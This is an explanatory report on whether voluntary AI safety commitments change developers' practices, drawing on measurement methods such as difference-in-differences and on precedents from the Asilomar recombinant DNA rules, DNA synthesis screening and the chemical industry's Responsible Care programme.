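# Voluntary AI safety and ethics commitments: whether shared frameworks change what developers do

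## What voluntary commitments are and how their effects are measured

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires an organisation to make or keep. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made many such promises since 2017 to governments, each other and the public. A shared framework is a set of principles or rules that several organisations agree to follow.

The case for shared frameworks is that one careful company cannot do much alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that coalitions usually handle AI risks better than single companies or countries do. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to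 use them.

It is hard to establish whether a voluntary agreement can supply that incentive. Companies sign for many reasons, some of which have little to do with changing what they do, and the companies that sign were often already careful.

### The main terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which can be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. The difference matters for voluntary commitments because a company could align a model perfectly with its own wishes and still release something that most people would object to. An alignment standard is an agreed rule for how developers should build, test and release AI systems so that the systems behave as intended. Besides alignment, many AI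 agreements cover deliberate misuse or theft of the model.

A signatory is an organisation that has formally put its name to a commitment. An organisation that only helped draft the text is not a signatory. The most important signatories here are frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable.

*Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), uses "voluntary" to mean only that the state does not require firms to join. Customers, campaigners and officials may still put strong pressure on them to do so.

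Agreements also differ in how precise they are. A general principle, such as that AI systems should be safe, is one almost anyone can sign because nobody can check whether it has been met. A specific pledge names an action, such as having outside experts test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before the company releases it. A code of practice sets out a whole procedure for testing, including who does it, what they record and whom they tell about serious incidents. Some codes have a legal backstop, meaning that a law or regulator, or a credible threat of one, supports the voluntary rule. A technical standard defines requirements precisely enough for an auditor to check each one.

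Technical standards usually take the most work to agree on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes standards for world trade, adopts a standard only if two thirds of the members that helped develop it and three quarters of all voting members approve. By 2010, 250,000 facilities in 155 countries participated in its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, according to Potoski and Prakash. Certification requires a third-party audit.

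### Why companies sign

Much of what researchers know about motives comes from environmental programmes, in which firms promise to do more than the law requires. Customers cannot see how a factory handles its waste, so a firm that behaves well may get no credit for it. Membership of a respected programme is a visible sign of good conduct. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a paper also titled *Green Clubs*, model the resulting reputation as a club good, meaning that only members can use the programme's name and one member's use leaves no less for the others.

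Firms may also join a programme to avoid damage to their reputation. Potoski and Prakash point out that investors may punish firms that stay out without rewarding those that join. Once most of an industry has signed, signing may be just a routine requirement of doing business.

Firms may also hope to prevent regulation. If an industry appears to be policing itself, the demand for new laws weakens. Failing that, membership may earn some goodwill from the regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised participants in its voluntary 33/50 programme no special treatment, but inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms.

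Another motive for making a public commitment is that it may help a company recruit and keep staff, which matters because research talent can be scarce. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that employees of technology companies care a great deal about the social effects of what they build.

The motive most specific to shared frameworks is wanting rivals to be bound too. Askell and colleagues explain this with a case in which several companies are developing similar systems and the first to finish gains the most. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its chances of winning rise and everyone else's fall, so the others cut as well. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but with riskier systems. Every company would have preferred that nobody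 cut, but any company that held back alone would have fallen behind. Economists call this a collective action problem, and an agreement that companies trust is one way to solve it.

How well this describes AI depends on how much developers gain by being first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage but concede there may be none, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. They think the most plausible reason drug companies, which also race, don't cut their safety testing is that regulation, liability and market forces have already made safety failures expensive for the firms that cause them.

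### Why signatories may not comply

Companies that sign a voluntary commitment can still be tempted to cut corners, because responsible development takes money and time and sometimes means giving up revenue from a product they decide not to build. Each signatory gains if it avoids these sacrifices while the others make them. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint, or from a programme's good name, without making the same sacrifices. A company can free-ride by refusing to sign and taking the customers that slower rivals lose, or by signing and carrying on as before.

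Potoski and Prakash identify three defences against free-riding by members: outside audits, compulsory disclosure and penalties. All of them cost money, and many sponsors do not use them. According to *Calling all volunteers*, a chapter on environmental self-regulation, most voluntary programmes lack adequate monitoring and enforcement.

Making a programme stricter also has a drawback, because fewer firms will join. Suppose a strict programme attracts ten firms that each cut pollution by 30 tonnes, and a lenient one attracts 100 firms that each cut it by five. The lenient programme achieves less per firm but removes 500 tonnes in total, compared with 300 for the strict one. High membership is less reassuring for AI. If the danger comes from one or two very capable models, many other signatories would do little to make up for the absence of a company that develops one of them.

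Vague wording lets a company fall short of a commitment without clearly breaking it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a promise to protect children, which could mean measures as different as blocking a model from generating abuse images and monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

Some firms fail to keep their commitments without acting in bad faith. A small firm may sign because a large customer insists, then find that it lacks the staff and knowledge to do what it promised. Training might help such a firm, but penalties would not help much.

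### Four stages of adoption

Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat joining a programme and adhering to its rules as separate decisions. For AI commitments, it is useful to divide adherence further, giving four stages at which an outsider can check adoption: signing, publishing a policy, changing practice, and keeping the promise when doing so puts the developer at a disadvantage.

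Signing is the easiest thing to verify, because checking it takes a dated text and a list of names. A signature shows only that the company was willing to make the promise in public.

To check whether a company has published a policy it committed to, a reader needs to compare the document with the original commitment. In AI the usual documents are the safety framework, in which a company describes how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them, and the model card, which reports a particular model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The reader also needs the publication date, because a policy published two years before the company signed the commitment cannot be a result of signing. Publication does not show that anyone inside the company follows the policy.

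Evidence of changed practice has to come from what people did: test records, security audits, incident reports, staff testimony, or third-party evaluation, meaning tests of a model by people outside the company that built it. It also has to cover the period before the commitment, to give a baseline. Such evidence is scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of compliance with company safety frameworks remain limited, partly because most of the frameworks are recent and no standard external audits exist. Delmas and Keller (2005) found a similar gap in research on environmental programmes, which had concentrated on why firms joined and paid little attention to whether they then met the requirements.

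Observers can see whether a company will keep a promise against its commercial interest only when the two conflict, such as when a model fails a safety test a week before its launch. They then need to know what the company decided, what it gave up, and whether the promise was the reason. A delayed release is weak evidence if the product was not ready anyway. Many AI promises are conditional, requiring stronger safeguards only once a model reaches some level of danger, so a company may go for years without having to make such a choice, and its record during that time doesn't show whether it would keep the promise.

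A company can also avoid the test by changing its promise beforehand. Reputations persist after the conduct that earned them ends, and Potoski and Prakash warn that a programme's sponsors may quietly weaken its rules once it has a good reputation. Anyone checking for costly compliance therefore needs the earlier versions of a policy as well as the current one.

### Separating the effect of a pledge from the kind of company that signs it

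Even with good measurements of practice, researchers have to work out how much of any improvement the pledge caused. In an invented example, they score two groups of companies on safety, from 0 to 100, before a pledge and again a year later.

| Average safety score (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Non-signatories | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Gap | 20 | 22 | +2 |

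Of the 22 points that the later scores alone would credit to the pledge, 20 were there before anyone signed. Crediting a pledge with good conduct its signatories already showed is called the selection effect. There is good reason to expect it, because Potoski and Prakash note that credible programmes tend to attract firms that were already doing more than the law required. This can help customers identify careful firms, but it is not a change in behaviour.

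Comparing the signatories with their own past gives 10 points, which is still too generous. The other companies improved by eight without signing anything, perhaps because customers became more demanding or testing tools got better. Subtracting their change from the signatories' change gives the estimate:

(80 − 70) − (58 − 50) = 2 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, a type used when nobody assigned the groups at random.

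The estimate is only as good as its central assumption, that both groups would have changed equally if there had been no pledge. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, write this "parallel trends" assumption as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | G = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | G = 0]

Here Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are the scores a company would have without the pledge, before and after its date. G is 1 for signatories and 0 for the rest, and E is the average. The left-hand side can't be measured because nobody can observe how signatories would have scored later had they not signed. If they would have gained 10 points anyway, the pledge had no effect, and if they would have gained only five, it raised their scores by five points rather than two.

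A lasting difference between the groups doesn't bias the comparison, because it cancels out in the subtraction. But the comparison can be biased if a company's decision to sign is related to how its score would have changed anyway. Ghanem and colleagues discuss the classic case of job training, where people enrol when their earnings are low. A company might likewise sign after a scandal, when its score is unusually poor and due to recover. Another might sign because it has just hired a large safety team. Ghanem and colleagues prove that a researcher who assumes nothing about why units join can rely on parallel trends only if every unit's outcome would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, which few people would believe of AI companies.

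Researchers often check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the pledge. This check is useful, but as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) explains, earlier trends are evidence only about the earlier period, and the groups may diverge afterwards for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

Errors can also hide a real effect. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) lists as one assumption that nobody changes in anticipation. If the signatories had raised their scores from 64 to 70 in the months before signing because they knew the pledge was coming, measuring from 64 would give an effect of eight points instead of the two in the table. Imitation also makes the effect look smaller, because when non-signatories copy signatories, the pledge causes part of the non-signatories' eight-point gain, and subtracting that gain removes this part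 from the estimate.

The effects of AI pledges are harder to measure because these pledges often have only a couple of dozen signatories or fewer. In a group of 20, a single company that gains 40 points raises the average by two points, which is the whole estimated effect. If nearly every frontier developer signs, the companies left for comparison do a different kind of work, which makes them a poor comparison group.

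### What scores based on public documents miss

The scores are another source of error because outsiders usually have to base them on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues scored companies on a 2023 pledge to the White House, giving a point only when a company's own public documents showed that it had done what an item required. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

Such a score can understate what a company has done, because a company that does the work without disclosing it gets zero, the same as one that does nothing. Companies sometimes have good reasons not to disclose. A detailed account of how a company guards its models would help someone steal them, and a company may not have the right to publish information shared with a government.

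A company's score can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in line with the pledge even when the same company's other actions contradicted them. Some companies also earned points on items that did not apply to them. For example, a firm with no image or audio models satisfied the items on labelling AI-generated images and sound. The scores also depend on judgement. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item and at first agreed on only 363, about three quarters, partly because the pledge was so loosely worded.

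These errors do not necessarily cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. A pledge may lead its signatories to document what they were already doing. Their scores would then rise faster than those of other companies, and the comparison would show an effect even though only their documentation had changed. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues recommend disclosures that outsiders can verify, such as a report six months after signing that states what the company did for each commitment and what it would not have done otherwise.

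## Self-imposed limits in biology: recombinant DNA and DNA synthesis

Biologists made voluntary safety commitments decades before AI companies did, so there is a longer record of what happened afterwards. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off some genetic experiments. Since 2009 an association of companies that make DNA to order has screened its members' customers and their orders.

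### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, producing recombinant DNA. They could attach the new DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference worried that a modified strain might escape and spread, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

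The result was an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), from a committee chaired by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. The 11 signatories asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories asked only for caution in experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria.

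They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile research might never happen as a result. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause was narrow, and scientists knew roughly when they could reconsider it.

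Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this judgement depends on no breach having come to light. It is still believable. Few groups could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew each other. Several signatories were leaders in the technique and were giving up work of their own. A scientist who broke the pause in secret would have gained little, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and publication would have exposed the breach. Most researchers also depended on public grants, and the letter had already drawn the attention of the agency that awarded many of them.

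Scientists also worried about what politicians might do. *Trust in Science*, an article on human gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Restraint was a way to keep control of their field, much as companies sign voluntary programmes to head off regulation.

The pause demanded little of researchers, since it lasted about seven months and most other genetic research continued. It is good evidence that a small profession can hold back briefly while it works out what to do. It is much weaker evidence that the same people would have held back for years, or while a rival made a fortune from the work they had paused.

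### Matching precautions to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from around the world, along with some lawyers and other guests, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with suitable safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment and experiments that nobody should yet do.

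| Estimated risk | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened host bacteria |
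| High | Some experiments that could make a microbe more harmful | Air locks, showers on leaving, incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |
| Too high for existing facilities | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or genes for toxins | Defer the experiment |

The weakened hosts were probably the most important idea. Participants realised they could breed bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory and use plasmids that could not move into other bacteria. Berg and colleagues expected these "biological barriers" to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Participants agreed to share the new strains freely and insisted that researchers test a strain before relying on it. Once the strains were available, a careful scientist no longer had to choose between stopping and taking the risk, which made the rules much easier to follow.

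Berg and colleagues called their risk ratings provisional. They wanted protection to be strictest at first and expected later research to show that many of the hazards were less serious or less likely than they feared.

### From guidelines to private companies

The NIH modelled its 1976 guidelines on the Asilomar rules, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopaedia entry. Research institutions had to set up biosafety committees to oversee the work. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines, so for most American academics the purely voluntary period lasted only two years.

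Competition tested researchers' compliance with the rules. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene and used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They reported that they had destroyed the resulting clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Some local governments acted on their own. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the guidelines compulsory for recombinant DNA research in the city. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend them to industry nationwide, but none became law. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme to review companies' projects while protecting their trade secrets.

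Companies had reasons to cooperate even without a national law. Local opposition could prevent a laboratory from opening, and any firm that hoped to sell a new drug would eventually need federal approval. An accident at a company that had ignored the guidelines would also have given Congress a strong reason to try again to pass a law. These pressures make it hard to isolate the effect of the voluntary scheme.

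The NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed only modest precautions. In experiments, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* had survived poorly in the gut, and virus DNA inside it had been much less infectious than some scientists had feared. Nobody was known to have fallen ill because of a recombinant organism. Researchers also found the rules burdensome and lobbied against them, so evidence wasn't the only influence. But the NIH made the changes in public and gave critics a chance to object, whereas Potoski and Prakash warn of quiet weakening in voluntary programmes.

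### Is Asilomar a good model?

Asilomar has become a standard example of responsible science, and AI researchers chose the same venue in 2017 to draw up principles. Signatories of a 2023 open letter called for a similar pause in AI development. Historians have been more critical of the conference, particularly around its fiftieth anniversary in 2025.

One complaint is that the agenda was too narrow. Participants concentrated on accidents and left aside deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat to the others.

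Defenders of the conference can reply that its narrow agenda made agreement possible. Scientists could test whether a strain survived outside the laboratory, but no experiment could have settled whether people ought to alter human genes. Governments were also dealing with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The convention is only a partial answer, since the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

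Critics also object that the scientists were judging themselves. Nearly everyone who decided whether the research should resume was a scientist, and many of them wanted to do the research themselves. Cobb's account of who was missing raises doubts about how representative even the scientists were. However, the conference was less purely American than people often assume. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key role in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

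The best evidence against the charge of self-interest is that the rules were later relaxed, which suggests the scientists had erred on the side of caution. They had also asked a public agency to take over writing the guidelines. Still, strict rules also served their interests if the alternative was a harsher law. The record shows that experts can regulate themselves cautiously when outsiders are watching, but not that they can be left to do so without oversight.

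The most serious difficulty in applying the model to an industry is that there was hardly any recombinant DNA industry in 1974, and no company stood to lose a product because of the pause. Still, commercial interest was closer than the popular story suggests. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces controversies over both public health and commercialisation back to experiments planned in Berg's laboratory. Two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed a method of copying genes in bacteria, and Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

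So some leading scientists had money at stake, or soon would, and they still kept to the pause. Asilomar cannot show how a voluntary rule holds up when established companies compete on price every day. The trade in made-to-order DNA is a better case for that.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies build DNA from sequences that customers send them. Much of modern medicine depends on this work, but it might also let someone obtain dangerous genetic material without a sample of the microbe it comes from. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus this way. In 2006, a *Guardian* journalist had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which embarrassed the industry.

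Some companies had started screening before then. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to firms such as Blue Heron Biotech, which tested screening software after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Companies wanted to prevent misuse and hoped to influence any regulation that followed. A 2004 US law on smallpox had alarmed them because its wording was so broad that they might accidentally commit a serious crime.

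In 2009 the DNA synthesis industry disagreed over how strict its rules should be. An association of German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to review suspicious orders. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a fully automated check against a list of worrying sequences. Their method was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Others in the field criticised the proposal, and it had failed by September.

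That November the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review. No law forced them to accept the more expensive standard, but they knew the US government was working on guidance. It published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch.

Members of the IGSC compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public collection of sequences. If the software finds a match of concern, an expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or investigate the customer further. Members also check customers' names against government lists, and they supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. They keep screening records for eight years.

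These requirements are specific, and an outsider with access to the records could check most of them. However, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a company must show that it can screen orders before joining the IGSC, but needs no retest afterwards. The IGSC had 23 members at the time.

It is also unclear how much of the screening the IGSC caused. Epstein and colleagues note that the German code, which the IGSC's protocol closely resembled, described what many firms were already doing. Because of this selection effect, the members' later screening is weak evidence that the consortium changed their behavior. Its clearer contributions were a common procedure and a shared database, which made it easier for other firms to start screening.

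### How much of the market screens

IGSC members account for about 80% of the market, by the usual estimate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, concludes that roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened.

Both numbers are rough. The five founders claimed about 80% of world gene synthesis capacity in their launch announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* records the consortium giving the same figure after it had grown. Capacity is not the same as sales or orders, and some companies outside the IGSC also screen. Without a count of orders, nobody can say whether coverage has risen or fallen since 2009.

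The remaining companies matter because a buyer refused by one firm can go to another. But coverage may not have to be complete to be useful. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of providers need to screen to reduce risk meaningfully, provided that outsiders cannot tell which ones do. That threshold is a share of companies, so a consortium with 80% of capacity might still fall well short of it.

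### The cost of screening

Companies that screen orders must pay for software and for experts to investigate doubtful ones. As DNA gets cheaper, those costs become a larger share of each sale. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some companies, including some in the United States, skip screening to save money, and that this gives them a competitive advantage. Askell and colleagues describe the same collective action problem among AI developers, though the saving on each DNA order may be small.

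Free software has reduced the burden of screening. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free and open-source screening tools and credits low-cost tools with helping screening spread. But screening still requires staff. When the US health department asked for comments in 2020, companies and other respondents complained that experts were expensive and hard to find.

The members have kept screening for 17 years despite cheaper competitors. They may have done so partly because an attack traced to a company's DNA would be a disaster for the company, and perhaps for the whole industry. Their largest customers also tend to be universities and drug companies, which have their own reputations to protect.

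Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 DNA synthesis companies supplied material that the testers believed screening should have stopped. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The consortium called the test misleading and said its members had screened both the orders and the customers correctly. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a failure. A single official standard might have settled that, but no such standard was mandatory at the time.

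### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

US officials first relied on voluntary guidance. The health department published its first version in 2010, after deciding that guidance would be easier to update than a law and would not need a new regulator. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, which found that most companies were complying. The institute also suggested requiring federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from companies that screen. These scientists bought a large share of the DNA sold in the United States, so the rule would give companies a strong incentive to screen.

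The government took up that idea much later. It expanded the guidance in 2023, and in 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that stated they followed its screening rules. The framework relied on the companies' own statements because officials had not yet developed a way to check them. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered a replacement within about three months, and the old framework lapsed. The replacement took 18 months, during which some researchers were unsure which rules applied to them.

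The new policy finally appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software verified by the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test the suppliers themselves, which should correct the main weakness of both the IGSC's entry test and the 2024 framework. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it is too early to know how strictly officials will enforce it.

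The policy has the same gap as the NIH guidelines of 1976, because it does not apply to private buyers who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them can still save money by not screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes several biosecurity experts who welcome the policy but see other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it leaves out the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will have enough money for the job.

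Many of the companies that screen voluntarily would now prefer a law. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe broad industry support for compulsory screening and note that companies rarely favour such requirements. A law would make their cheaper rivals bear the same costs, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also favour large companies that can afford to comply. In June 2026, scientists and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

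Both houses of Congress are considering bills that would cover the private market. The European Union is considering a similar law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

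## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

The chemical and nuclear power industries began these self-regulation efforts after disasters, whereas DNA synthesis companies started screening orders before any known attack with made-to-order DNA. When a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. Chemical companies created a code of conduct called Responsible Care in response to a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people.

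Both industries had learned that one company's accident could hurt all the others. Barnett and King note in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that US regulators had approved no new nuclear plants since Three Mile Island. They quote INPO's founding chairman from *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Companies in that position have a strong reason to police each other, but the two industries did so very differently.

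### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985. The main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

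Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies which procedures to set up but let them choose their own targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that it could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

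Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

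Researchers disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Optimists thought informal pressure might be enough, because executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers and members can teach each other cheaper ways to cut pollution. Sceptics expected companies with poor records to free-ride. King and Lenox add that membership could act as a "smoke screen", so that outsiders couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones.

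### How members' pollution compared with that of other firms

King and Lenox could test these predictions because US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996, which cover three years before the programme took effect and seven years after. Their data included 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but these were mostly large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

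Simply adding up the pounds of chemicals released would have been misleading, because some are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity in pounds)

One pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are their reportable quantities. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. They used the gap between actual and predicted emissions to measure how dirty the plant was for its size and branch.

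Companies were more likely to be members if they had dirtier plants, belonged to the more polluting branches of the industry or had well-known names. Voluntary programmes usually look more effective than they are because they attract good performers, but this one attracted the firms with the worst records, which had the most to gain from shared advice and a respectable label. Some members may also have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

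Members did not cut emissions faster than other firms. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than two, a difference-in-differences estimate of roughly minus nine points. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction without having done more than its competitors.

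King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped indirectly, by drawing the attention of campaigners and officials to companies that had not joined. If so, the programme improved the industry as a whole, and comparing members with non-members understates its effect.

The study's evidence that members did no better than non-members is stronger than its evidence that they did worse. In a test that controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, this test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the study, and few did.

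King and Lenox conclude that Responsible Care failed because companies could join it, benefit from its reputation and face no penalty for poor conduct. Barnett and King found that the harm one company's accident did to the rest of the industry grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. This suggests that the programme protected the industry's reputation, even though its members' emissions fell no faster than those of other companies.

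### Later studies of pollution and accidents

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables to allow for the selection effect. This method requires a factor that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied.

An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives a hypothetical example in which local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and if it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. Any change in pollution at the Louisiana plant is therefore more likely to come from membership. The reasoning fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

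The published study covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is doubtful because the earlier version, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, put the effect between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. Neither version suggests that the programme cut pollution by much.

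The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a smaller but still worthwhile estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

One plausible reason for the contrast is that many accidents harm the company itself. An explosion can destroy its equipment and halt production, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. Routine emissions mostly harm people living nearby.

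This would also help to explain a more favourable verdict from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reviewed safety programmes in other industries after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It reported that Responsible Care had succeeded mainly because executives from leading firms pressed others to follow the codes. That may be true of accidents, but the emissions data do not support it.

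### Adding outside certification

By 2002 the programme was becoming redundant. Government rules covered 75% of the activities it had originally required, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association replaced the codes with a new management system and announced that independent auditors would certify it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to Lenox's criticisms by saying that the old codes were already gone. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

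This reform addressed the weakness that King and Lenox had identified, but it made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies would probably have detected a large benefit, though they could have missed a small one.

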